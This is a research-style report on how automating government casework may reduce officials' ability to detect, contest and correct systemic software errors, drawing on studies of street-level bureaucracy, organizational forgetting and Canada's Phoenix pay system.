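# Whether automating public administration removes the people who would notice AI failures

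## How officials notice that a system is wrong

Governments decide huge numbers of individual cases, such as who receives a benefit, how much tax a household owes and which driver pays a fine. An official used to read each file and decide the case. Since the 1960s, agencies have handed more and more of this work to software, first to programs that stored records and printed letters, then to programs that made the decision, and lately to systems that run on language models. The change most affects front-line officials, the public employees who handle individual cases or deal directly with the people affected, such as caseworkers, pay advisers and benefits officers. Agencies that automate often cut these jobs or reassign the people who held them.

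Some of the officials whom automation replaces would have been the first to see the software go wrong. A systemic error is a fault in a rule, dataset or model that repeats across many cases, unlike one official's slip, which harms one applicant. To end a systemic error, people must notice it (detection), challenge it effectively (contestation) and put it right (correction). The question is whether automation makes it less likely that all three happen, and if so, how. Perhaps nobody looks at the cases any more, or people still look but can no longer tell when one is wrong. Or they may be able to tell, but nobody with authority listens, in which case the job cuts are not the cause and rehiring would not help much.

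### What a caseworker knows

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), the classic account of front-line work, examines discretion, an official's freedom to decide how a rule applies to a particular person. Lipsky observed that welfare departments had encyclopedic regulations that changed constantly, so nobody could expect clerks to follow more than the basic ones. Many situations were also too complicated, or required too much human judgment, for written rules to cover. Because front-line officials apply rules to individual cases, they are well placed to notice when a rule does not fit the facts.

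Officials who notice that a rule is wrong may work around it without reporting it. Lipsky describes the hospitals of the US Veterans Administration, whose rules barred doctors from treating outpatients, except under "Pre-Bedcare", a programme for patients who needed tests before an expected admission. Doctors put veterans on the Pre-Bedcare list and then admitted very few of them. When the agency finally allowed outpatient treatment, the new programme at one hospital took in 148 patients in five months, 51 of them directly from Pre-Bedcare, which fell from 122 patients to 73. Lipsky inferred that the doctors had been treating outpatients all along under the pretence that they were awaiting admission. The doctors had recognised that the rule was bad, but by working around it case by case they kept the problem out of the official figures.

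Officials can also sense that a file is wrong before they can say why. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but cannot explain how they do it. Tacit knowledge is know-how of this kind, which people use but have not written down and often cannot fully state. In an earlier article, Polanyi explained that we rely on many small clues while we attend to the whole they make up, and that a clue loses its meaning when we turn our full attention to it.

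Casework offers many examples of tacit knowledge. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe Dutch student-grant officials who sometimes had to estimate the income of parents who ran small shops without adequate accounts. Most of these officials knew their students from year to year, and occasionally phoned a student or the dean to ask how things were going. An official asked to write down how they made such an estimate would probably leave out most of the method. A handover file would then lack it too, and the agency would lose part of its institutional memory, which is whatever an organization can still recall and use about its past decisions, rules and mistakes, whether through people, records or routines. Even while the official is still there, tacit knowledge may help them recognize an error but gives them very little with which to prove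 it to a manager.

### From deciding cases to designing rules

The same grants office gradually handed its decisions over to software. It installed its first computers in the mid-1960s to store data and print decisions. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision and an official pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms, the computer decided and printed the result, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Bovens and Zouridis call the old arrangement a street-level bureaucracy and the button-pressing and form-typing stage a screen-level bureaucracy. They call the end point, where nobody handles individual cases, a system-level bureaucracy.

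In a system-level bureaucracy, discretion moves to the designers, lawyers and programmers who turn the statute into code, because they must choose definitions and settle vague terms. The designers of the student-finance system made one such choice about travel expenses, and it took litigation in an administrative court to reject it. An official who misread the same provision would have misapplied it only to the students on that official's list, but the system applied the designers' reading to everyone.

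Dutch speeding fines illustrate this loss. A patrol officer used to stop the driver and could settle for a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. From 1990, cameras recorded the offence and a central collection agency issued a fixed fine with no human involvement. A missing sign is a small systemic error, since it produces a wrong fine for every driver caught there, but there was no longer an officer at the roadside. A prosecutor looked at the case only if the driver appealed, which few did, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign. Complaining was also awkward, because the penalty notice did not at first carry the agency's telephone number. Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed law, and they leave open whether it extends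 to teaching, nursing or policing.

### Watching a system that usually works

Few agencies remove everybody, and the usual safeguard is human review, in which a person examines a system's output and can change it before it takes effect. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about operators in process plants and on flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why this kind of job is so hard. Designers automate what they can specify and leave operators to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. But operators develop their knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results, and they lose it without practice. The first generation of monitors does well because its members once ran the plant by hand, but later generations never did. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for a person to judge the decisions of a computer that is there because it decides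 better or faster than people do.

*AI and Government Workers* (Shorey 2025) summarizes Virginia Eubanks's account of Indiana's reform of its Medicaid and food-aid applications. Online data entry and a central call centre replaced interviews with career caseworkers. The new staff received the complex calls but lacked the experience to evaluate them. Denials rose by 50 percent, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, until many burned out and left. The case fits Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks well, but the effects of inexperience and overload cannot be separated, because the same staff were also overwhelmed by millions of pages of documents.

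Deskilling and automation bias can both keep a reviewer from catching a system's errors. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do or judge a task because a system now does it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Official descriptions tend to omit both risks. For example, a public register's entry for Avola, a tool that supports benefits decisions, presents the caseworker as having the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because it depends on the caseworker recognizing the tool's errors and feeling free to reject them.

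Part of Bainbridge's case applies poorly to offices, because her operators had seconds or minutes to act and a benefits officer usually has days. She thought people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Her point that knowledge fades does apply, as does her warning that automatic control can camouflage a failure until it is out of hand, which led her to argue that automatic systems should fail obviously. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) describe a similar trap for whole agencies, which they call "failure by success": early gains in efficiency encourage more delegation, the agency loses its own expertise, and taking the work back becomes hard. Their experiment measured British citizens' trust and sense of control, so the part about lost expertise remains theory.

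### Seeing, recognizing and being heard

These accounts suggest that for an official's warning to work, the official has to see the case, recognize that it is wrong, and get a hearing from someone able to fix the system. With the speed camera, no official sees the case, and the Indiana call centre made it harder for staff to recognize that a case was wrong. As for getting a hearing, Lipsky noted that managers care about results and costs, and about the process only where it exposes them to criticism. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, add that officials differ in their moral outlook, and that this variety makes whistle-blowing and the questioning of instructions possible. If uniform software replaces many different people, fewer of them remain to object. This is an argument from political theory, and they offer no measurements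 to support it.

An illustrative model, devised for this report, estimates how many faulty cases occur before a warning leads to action. Let s be the probability that an official sees a given faulty case, d the probability that an official who sees it recognizes the system's fault, and r the probability that someone able to fix the system then hears the warning and acts on it. Each faulty case has a probability of s × d × r of producing an effective warning. If the cases are independent, the expected number of faulty cases up to and including the one that triggers the first such warning is 1/(s × d × r).

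| Situation | s | d | r | Expected faulty cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials see every case | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Officials see one case in fifty | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Officials see every case, managers rarely listen | 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 20,000 |

Because the links are multiplied together, strength in one cannot make up for a near-zero in another. An agency that keeps every caseworker can still do worse than one that automated nearly everything, if it silences its caseworkers thoroughly enough. The figures are averages, and about one time in twenty the agency in the first row would process some 600 faulty cases before the warning came. The formula covers only officials. If the agency in the second row also had an appeals body that independently raised an effective alarm in one faulty case out of 200, the expected number of faulty cases before a warning would drop from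 10,000 to about 196. The quality of the substitutes therefore matters as much as the number of officials lost.

The independence assumption fails in several ways, which can lengthen or shorten the expected wait. Officials share training and look at the same screens, so if one of them misses a fault, the others probably will too. If half of all faults are fairly visible (d = 0.09) and half are obscure (d = 0.01), the average d is still 0.05, but the expected wait in the first row rises from 200 cases to about 556. A weakness in one link can also weaken another. Officials who see one case in fifty get little practice, and if d falls to 0.01 as a result, the expected wait in the second row rises from 10,000 cases to 50,000. Repetition can shorten the wait, because an official who meets the same oddity for the tenth time is more likely to see a pattern, and a manager will find a tenth complaint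 harder to dismiss than a first.

Officials also don't see a random sample of cases. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, points out that many of the listed tools flag or rank cases, which leaves the outcome to people but determines which cases get their attention. If staff open only flagged files, there is almost no chance that they will see the case of a person wrongly left unflagged, however many reviewers the agency employs.

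### The case that software makes errors easier to find

Nothing so far shows that officials are good at catching errors, and they also make their own. Lipsky wrote that front-line workers at their worst give in to favoritism and stereotyping. In the Dutch grants office, the department head once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Girls could receive less than boys on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions in comparable agencies rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors arose where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily, so partial automation may be worse than full automation or none.

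A rival hypothesis is that automation makes systemic errors easier to find. Software can keep a complete, searchable record of what it did. Its mistakes are also uniform, so an agency that understands one complaint can use it to find everyone else with the same problem. The prejudices of a hundred officials are harder to trace because they are spread across a hundred caseloads. Software can also check officials' work. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags mistakes in US food-aid cases before payment, though it assumes the rates at which mistakes are detected and corrected. Schmitz and Bryson are also hopeful about software's records, but they caution that a digital system won't necessarily keep the records that accountability requires.

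This argument is strongest for errors of execution, such as a miscalculated sum or a dropped field. It is weaker when the rule does not fit the circumstances. For the road with the missing sign, the speed camera's log would show an accurate speed, the prescribed fine and, usually, a prompt payment. It would not show that the sign was missing, so someone would have to report that. The two hypotheses also predict different histories. If officials matter, their warnings should appear early in the record of a failure and become rarer as they leave. If the rival view is right, data analysis should find systemic errors sooner than staff did, and agencies should lose little when the staff leave.

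### Rules, risk scores and agents

How visible an error is depends heavily on the kind of software. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort government systems into five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. They judged that 41 percent of the influential papers they reviewed drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support. This mistake is easy to repeat when most well-documented failures involve older technology.

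Their hand-coded type is the rule-based system, software that applies fixed, human-written rules. Examples include the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California, which typically failed because a rule was coded wrongly. An official who knows the statute can in principle work out a case by hand and see that the system's answer is wrong. That gets harder when thousands of rules interact, or when each rule looks harmless. Rystrøm and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment, and so excludes women on maternity leave.

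A single case rarely shows that a statistical risk score is wrong, because the score estimates a probability from past data. If a family scores high and nothing bad happens, the score was not necessarily wrong. Experts can inspect the learned formula of a glass-box system, but even they have difficulty inspecting a black-box one. Officials can still notice some errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a glass-box tool gives call workers at a child-welfare hotline a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a glitch fed the tool wrong inputs, often false zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the workers followed the recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers had heard the call and could consult the family's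 records, so they could compare the score with other information. This is good evidence from real decisions that people can recognize a bad output, but most of the wrong scores were only slightly off, and overriding one score does not reveal that the inputs are broken.

General-purpose systems such as chatbots run on language models. New York City's chatbot for business owners told users that an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, which is illegal. Any labour-law official would have recognized the error, but no official took part in the conversations, and journalists found it by testing the chatbot. Rystrøm and colleagues add that a language model's explanation of its answer need not reflect how it reached that answer. With AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, the fault may also lie in the sequence of steps rather than in any one output, so they argue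 for oversight while the system runs. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) acknowledges that agents could support accountability by helping with documentation, or hinder it because their workings are so hard to explain. The rival hypothesis is also somewhat weaker here, since a language model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, which makes its mistakes less uniform than those of a coded rule.

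Fluent text also hides errors, contrary to Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. Shorey gives the example of machine translation in benefits offices, where confusing "fired" with "laid off" can affect a decision on unemployment insurance. An official who does not speak the other language sees a polished document and cannot tell that it contains a mistake.

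## What organizations forget when experienced staff leave

An agency that replaces its caseworkers with software keeps their files and manuals but loses whatever they knew and had not written down. Some of that knowledge was held by individuals, and some depended on informal contacts between teams, which break when the colleague who linked them leaves. Some of it never forms again, because the work that used to teach newcomers no longer exists.

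Researchers have studied all of these losses, but mostly outside benefits offices and in workplaces without modern AI. They have usually measured an organization's speed, costs or openness to innovation, and rarely the number of errors its staff catch. The claim that an agency will stop noticing faulty software is therefore an inference from their results.

### How fast production knowledge decays

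The best-known measurements come from the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Manufacturers generally need less labour per unit as they gain experience, and the usual way to measure experience was to add up everything a plant had ever produced. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple allowed experience to fade instead. In their model, a yard's stock of knowledge K in month t is

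K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t)

where q(t) is that month's output and λ is the share of old knowledge that survives from one month to the next. If λ equals 1, the yard forgets nothing. They found that it was well below 1. Hidalgo, whom kingcnut quotes in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts the loss at 15 to 25 percent a month.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, disputed this. He built new data from primary sources in the US National Archives and controlled for changes in the mix of ships that the yards produced. His rates of forgetting were much smaller, and he concluded that they "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's figure at 3 to 6 percent a month. The gap between the two studies is large in practice, as simple compounding shows:

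| Estimate | Monthly loss | Knowledge left after a year without production | Time until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, high | 25% | 3% | 2.4 months |
| Argote and colleagues, low | 15% | 14% | 4.3 months |
| Thompson, high | 6% | 48% | 11 months |
| Thompson, low | 3% | 69% | 23 months |

If casework behaved like the first row, an agency that stopped deciding cases by hand would have almost no expertise left after a year. If it behaved like the last row, the agency could resume after two years with half its expertise. Performance also falls more slowly than knowledge. Suppose that each doubling of experience cuts the labour per ship by 20 percent. A yard that forgets half of what it knew then needs 25 percent more labour per ship.

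Neither study shows that departing workers took the knowledge with them. Argote and her colleagues found that hiring and departures had no significant effect on the yards' output. They also found that yards which started later were more productive from the beginning, so some know-how must have passed between yards. If Thompson is right that the yards lost little of their knowledge, much of it was probably built into designs, tools and routines that remained when individual welders left.

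Aircraft production gives more support to the idea of forgetting. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found that a commercial aircraft manufacturer's costs did not simply fall as it built more planes. A model in which experience depreciates over time fitted the data much better. But rising costs may have other causes. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* recounts how Nickelsburg and Pilarski, economists who had worked on costs at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, asked whether workers really forget when an assembly line slows down or whether other disruptions raise costs.

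Output can also be a misleading measure of what an organization knows. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) examines Calship, one of the programme's largest yards, where output per worker had risen impressively. Thompson found that the increase coincided with heavier investment in equipment and a fall in quality, which he measured by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. A manager who looked only at labour per ship would have seen steady improvement. A benefits agency that tracks cases closed per employee could make the same mistake, because that count includes cases decided wrongly.

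### Why headcount understates the damage

Employees also learn from one another, and a staffing table does not record who asks whom for help. In *Downsizing in a learning organization*, Fisher and White (2000) treated an organization's capacity to learn as a product of the social network among its staff. They proposed that the damage from job cuts is a nonlinear function of the network's size and exceeds what headcount ratios imply.

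This is partly because the number of possible contacts falls faster than the number of staff. A hundred employees can form 4,950 pairs, and eighty can form 3,160, so a 20 percent cut removes 36 percent of the possible contacts. Nobody talks to all of their colleagues, so it matters even more who leaves. Suppose two teams of ten are linked only by one liaison officer. With the officer there, all 21 people can reach each other, which makes 210 pairs. If the officer leaves, only the 90 pairs within the teams remain, so losing 5 percent of the staff removes 57 percent of the connections.

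Correcting faulty software depends on a connection between the official who sees an odd decision and someone who can change the code. Suppose a benefits officer spots the same strange deduction in several files and mentions it to a colleague who used to work with the programmers. No manual describes this route. After the colleague leaves, the officer can still recognize the problem but has to file a ticket with a help desk that treats each case as a separate complaint. The warning is less likely to be heard, even though just as many officers could give one.

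Fisher and White offered a theory but did not measure any of this. In *Network Destruction*, Shah (2000) studied layoff survivors and distinguished between those who lost friends and those who lost colleagues in similar network positions, but the study covers survivors' reactions rather than errors. Cuts could even help in some agencies, because a warning that passes through two layers of management instead of four has fewer places to get stuck. Whether a cut helps or harms depends on which links it removes, and agencies rarely have a map of those links.

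### The textbook that could not be written

In a detailed 1995 study of knowledge that is hard to write down, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons by letting the people who knew how to build them die out. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories, including designers and computing experts. A version of the study appears as a chapter in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines*.

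By the 1980s these designers relied on simulation programs, which they called codes, of 100,000 to a million lines each. The codes, which were not AI, rested on well-established physics but still contained approximations. Designers counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. One warned that several models could fit the same test result, and that a model that looked fine in some circumstances might be completely wrong in others. Experienced designers therefore needed a feel for which parts of a code to trust. One had tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". Interviewees thought a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. They estimated that the United States had around fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty.

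Attempts to copy the first atomic bomb support the same conclusion. Mackenzie and Spinardi's summary of their own work, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet physicists were excellent and had Stalin's full support, yet they needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though it had sent scientists to the original project.

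There are reasons to discount some of this evidence. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only cause of the delay. The interviewees were also worried about a ban on nuclear testing that was under discussion, which gave them a reason to claim that nobody could replace them. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that relevant skills can come from civilian nuclear power, and that there may be a simpler route to a crude weapon. Bomb design is also far less regular than benefits law, most of which is written down.

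Even so, this is the closest match to the problem of noticing AI failures, because the knowledge at stake was when to distrust a computer. An official who uses a risk score needs a similar sense of when it fails, for example that it works for salaried employees but not for people with irregular earnings. The designers also did not use a new code until it had correctly predicted the results of earlier tests. Agencies could likewise run new software on old cases while the officials who decided them are still there to explain the differences. Canada gave up much of that opportunity when it cut its pay advisers before launching the Phoenix pay system, as did Denmark when its tax agency cut staff before it had working software.

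### When the training work disappears

Nuclear weapons designers learned their judgment as apprentices. A junior designer ran a simulation, interpreted the output and took it to a senior colleague who had seen real explosions. Tests then showed whose judgment had been good. MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that a permanent test ban would make designers much more dependent on simulation, which worried many of them. The laboratories could keep every employee and document and still lose the means of training their successors.

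New benefits officers probably learn to recognize unusual claims by handling routine ones. After several hundred, with supervisors and appeals correcting their mistakes, they know what an ordinary claim looks like. But routine claims are also the easiest to automate. A newcomer who starts with the difficult claims that remain has never done the ordinary work, like the later generations of plant operators Bainbridge described, and so has no sense of a normal case to compare a strange one with. An experiment on individual reviewers can measure how quickly a skill fades, but it is much harder to design one for a skill that a whole cohort never learned.

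The loss can also go unnoticed for years. An office might have fifty experienced officials, a tenth of whom leave each year, and five trainees who finish a five-year apprenticeship each year. If it stops taking trainees for four years, the number of experienced officials holds steady at first because those already in training continue to qualify. The number starts to fall after year five, and by year nine only about 33 are left. By then the managers who made the decision have probably moved on. If software takes over the cases trainees practise on, the existing trainees stop learning too, and the number drops to about 30 within five years. The staffing figures may not show the problem in either case, since the office can fill every vacancy with inexperienced staff.

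### Forgetting in government

Public agencies also forget for reasons unrelated to automation, which makes it harder to tell what automation adds. In *Institutional Amnesia*, Pollitt (2000) defined the problem as a declining ability and willingness of public bodies to use relevant past experience. He distinguished four cases: an agency never records a decision, loses the record, cannot retrieve it quickly, or could retrieve it easily but doesn't think to look. A language model that searches old files might help with records that are hard to retrieve, and perhaps with those nobody thinks to look for, but it cannot help with decisions that nobody recorded.

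Pollitt blamed organizational forgetting on constant restructuring, changes in how agencies store records, the decline of the lifelong public career and a management fashion for starting afresh. Britain's National Health Service went through five major restructurings between 1982 and 1998. One new hospital chief executive told Pollitt proudly that she had removed all but one of her directors of service within 18 months. At OFTEL, the British telecommunications regulator, staff turnover was so high that consultants were sometimes the best available source of institutional memory. A European Commission official said planners made little use of the many earlier evaluations in the archives because staff had no time to read them and moved on so often that some did not know they existed.

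These are anecdotes, as Pollitt acknowledged. He wrote that nobody could estimate the extent of the problem because "the research has not been done". In *Bureaucracies Remember, Post-Bureaucratic Organizations Forget?* (2009), he proposed more specifically that newer forms of public organization remember and learn less well than traditional bureaucracies, and compared this hypothesis with the evidence then available. If the hypothesis is right, an agency that has gone through years of reorganization may have lost most of its institutional memory before it automates its casework.

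Jan Wynen, Koen Verhoest and Bjorn Kleizen found in *More Reforms, Less Innovation?* (2017) that public organizations with a history of frequent structural reform had cultures less oriented towards innovation. *Just Keep Silent* (2020), which they wrote with other colleagues, linked successive reforms to defensive silence, in which employees withhold what they know to protect themselves. The finding on silence is more relevant here because it bears directly on whether anybody reports a faulty system. When a government reorganizes an office and automates it at the same time, either change could cause a later drop in warnings.

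Stark and Head's *Institutional amnesia and public policy* draws on 100 interviews with senior policy practitioners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, who saw forgetting as a threat to their administrations' performance. Stark's *Explaining institutional amnesia in government* (2019) gives four explanations for why some agencies forget more than others: organizational churn, limited capacity to absorb knowledge, deliberate strategic decisions, and the stories that members tell about the past. Only churn is mainly about people leaving, so an agency with a stable workforce can also forget.

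When the Australian government invited its employees to take part in a survey on institutional amnesia, APS Reform's *Research Project on 'Institutional Amnesia' in the Public Service* stated that data on the relationship between corporate memory and performance "does not exist". The project's results have since appeared in *Institutional Amnesia and Public Administration*, in which Stark, Gajural and colleagues combined survey responses from 1,608 public servants in Australia, New Zealand and Britain with 75 interviews. They found that amnesia leads agencies to recycle old ideas and practices and makes staff relearn how to find information, but in some cases it also created conditions in which officials could deal with long-standing problems.

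In a survey like this, people can report that history is repeating itself only if they remember it, so the agencies that have lost the most knowledge may have the fewest employees who can recognize the repetition. Long-serving employees may also overrate the value of what they remember. The findings still have some value, but these problems make it risky to use them to measure how much knowledge an agency has lost.

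### Habits worth losing

Some of what experienced staff know is wrong or out of date. Pollitt noted that many organizations that forget their past also cling to procedures that no longer serve them. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, presents a framework to help companies decide which knowledge to keep and which to discard. In a public agency, turnover can remove some bad knowledge by accident. For example, the agency presumably lost a bad rule of thumb when the Dutch grants official who refused money to a student with a car left.

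When experienced staff leave, an organization can lose useful knowledge along with bad habits. Easterby-Smith and Lyles point out that organizations may forget why they set up a particular system or routine. A second signature on a benefits decision looks like waste to a manager who never heard about the error that prompted it. Written procedures best preserve what staff knew when they include the reason for each rule and when a later reader can test the result. In the weapons laboratories, for instance, inspectors could check the machining of a part without knowing how the machinist had done it. They had no such test for some of the bonds between metals, so they depended on the skill of the person who made them.

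Experience can also cause a systemic error and keep staff from noticing it. According to MacKenzie, staff at the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary in England planned a form of radiotherapy that rotates the beam around the tumour. This brings the source closer to the patient's skin than in standard treatment, so staff had always calculated a correction by hand to avoid an overdose. In 1982 the hospital introduced planning software that already made the correction, but nobody realized this, and staff kept applying their own as well. Over nine years, about 1,000 patients received too little radiation. A later investigation found that the error may have harmed 492 of them, and clinicians judged that it had caused tens of deaths rather than hundreds.

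The hospital discovered the error in 1991, when it installed a new computer planning system. Its staff had kept their skills, saw every patient and had years to notice the error. But radiotherapy often fails even when the dose is correct, so a patient's failure to recover was not a clear sign of a mistake. The staff also understood the old calculation better than they understood the software that now performed it. Keeping experienced staff would not have helped unless somebody had also told them what that software did.

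## Canada's Phoenix pay system: pay advisers cut before launch

In February 2016 the Canadian government began paying its employees through Phoenix, a commercial payroll program customized by IBM. Phoenix was a rule-based system, not AI, and it replaced 40-year-old software. Over the previous four years the government had cut most of the staff who handled pay in 46 departments and agencies. Soon after the launch, federal employees began to receive too much money, too little or none at all.

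### The plan and its arithmetic

Pay advisers processed changes to employees' pay, answered their questions and corrected errors. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), about 2,000 advisers worked in 101 departments and agencies before the reform. Between 2012 and early 2016 the government cut about 1,200 of these positions in 46 departments. It replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff at a single pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and expected to save about C$70 million a year. The other 55 departments also switched to Phoenix but kept their roughly 800 advisers.

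The new software had to encode more than 80,000 pay rules from over 105 collective agreements and other contracts. It also had to exchange data with 34 personnel systems. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, added more than 200 custom programs to handle all this.

The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that a pay adviser handled 184 employees' files on average before the reform. The department expected this to rise to 200 after centralization and to at least 400 once Phoenix was running. At 400 files each, 460 advisers could handle 184,000 files, exactly the number of employees in the 46 departments. The plan therefore had no spare capacity and could succeed only if advisers more than doubled their output as soon as the software arrived.

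### Cutting the software to fit the budget

In 2012 IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million, but the government had approved only C$155 million. The three executives who ran the project removed or deferred more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, instead of asking for more money. Auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions that advisers were supposed to have at launch and found 30 missing. A fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and the department had not retested those.

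The department had planned to pilot Phoenix in one department first, while the old system continued to issue the real pay. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot and went ahead without one, because Phoenix still had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch.

The department also never completed the final round of testing, in which pay advisers were to try the system themselves. It invited only six departments and gave their advisers vague instructions. The consulting firm Goss Gilroy examined these tests in *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative* (2018), a report for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat based on almost 40 interviews and eight workshops. The firm heard that departments usually did not test the most complex types of pay, such as seasonal, part-time and acting pay. An experienced adviser would have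 known that these were the most likely to go wrong.

A month before launch, Phoenix had 69 known defects of the kinds the consultants listed, 19 of them major. Pay advisers were to work around most of these defects by hand as a temporary solution. The government was relying on advisers to make up for the software's faults after cutting their numbers because it assumed the software would work.

### Warnings that did not stop the launch

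Many people foresaw problems with Phoenix. In January 2016, 14 departments told Public Services and Procurement Canada that they had serious concerns about training, testing and the pay centre's ability to cope. Departments also reported that errors in transferred data put hundreds of employees at risk of receiving the wrong pay or none. The advisers' union had repeatedly objected that 550 people could not run the pay centre. In February, Gartner, a technology consultancy, recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay and running the old system alongside the new one.

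The executives did not act on these warnings. At a meeting in late January, officials assured more than 30 deputy ministers and associate deputy ministers, the senior civil servants who run departments, that they had resolved the problems or had procedures to deal with them. In February the executives told their own deputy minister that everything was ready. All his information about the project came through them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultants also heard that the department's culture discouraged bad news. Some executives had dismissed concerns by saying that the project was just "replacing a giant calculator".

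Cutting the advisers also made it harder to postpone the launch. Over 700 received layoff notices in October 2014, effective on 1 April 2016, and withdrawing the notices would have broken the terms agreed with the unions unless senior officials obtained an exception. Many advisers found other jobs before then, which left departments short of staff before Phoenix arrived. At the January meeting, officials said that a delay would leave too little money and too few advisers to keep the old system running. Gartner's advice to run both systems in parallel was sound, but by then the government had let go many of the people needed to follow it.

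### What happened to people's pay

About 30 percent of employees had an error in their paycheque in April 2016, and 51 percent did a year later, according to a sample that the Auditor General of Canada used to audit the government's accounts. Errors included late payments as well as wrong amounts. In April 2016, 34 departments had already moved to Phoenix and the other 67 had not, so part of the rise may reflect the arrival of that second group. Without an error rate from before February 2016, nobody can say how much worse Phoenix was than the old system on this measure.

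The queue at Miramichi grew even faster, from about 95,600 outstanding pay requests just before the launch to 494,500 by June 2017. More than 150,000 employees were waiting for the centre to deal with at least one request, and about 49,000 of them had waited over a year. By then, departments estimated that the government owed C$228 million to 51,000 employees and that another 59,000 owed it C$295 million.

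The department took four months after the launch to recognize that it had a serious problem, and about another year to understand it better. At first it blamed many of the errors on staff who did not know how or when to enter data. It did not track pay errors and could not say how many of the outstanding requests were corrections. Officials told the auditors that the causes were too varied for anyone to reasonably expect them to track this. By June 2017 the department had analysed only six of its roughly 200 custom programs. Advisers in Miramichi could see that individual requests were failing, but many of those the auditors surveyed often did not know why Phoenix had rejected them. Advisers could report failures to a help desk, so the weak point was the analysis that should have linked the failures.

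Phoenix also weakened an existing human check. Each department was supposed to review and authorize its employees' pay before it went out. But entering some kinds of data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so the department running Phoenix restricted access during the calculations. Advisers could not use parts of the system for about five of the ten working days in each pay cycle. Departments often learned at the last minute when they would have access, and had to check pay in the evening or at weekends. The auditors concluded that departments might have missed errors as a result. Any missed error then had to join the queue as a new request.

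### One employee's acting pay

Acting pay is the higher rate an employee earns while temporarily filling a more senior job. It accounted for about a quarter of the outstanding requests. The example below uses invented salaries and dates to show how an error could develop.

Suppose an employee normally earns C$2,700 every two weeks and starts to fill in for her supervisor at C$3,000. Her manager submits the form after four paydays, when the government already owes her C$1,200. Late forms were normal, and more than half of all pay transactions concerned events at least 60 days in the past. The request then waits in Miramichi for six more paydays, close to the average delay in 2017. By the time an adviser processes it, the government owes her C$3,000.

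Her supervisor returns after the tenth payday, and the manager promptly sends a second form to end the higher rate. This form also goes unprocessed for six paydays. By then an adviser has processed the first form and raised her pay, so she receives C$300 too much each payday, or C$1,800 in total. She was underpaid before and is now overpaid, even though Phoenix calculated every amount correctly from the information it had.

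An adviser in her own department could have caught this in several places. The adviser would have noticed the old start date on the first form, checked whether the employee had served the minimum period her collective agreement required, and worked out the arrears. The adviser could also have called the manager to find out when the supervisor was due back. Even if both forms had arrived late, an adviser who knew the office would probably have dealt with them together. Miramichi's priorities kept changing, and for much of this period it sorted its work by type of request. It began to work through some employees' requests together only in June 2017, to prepare for new collective agreements.

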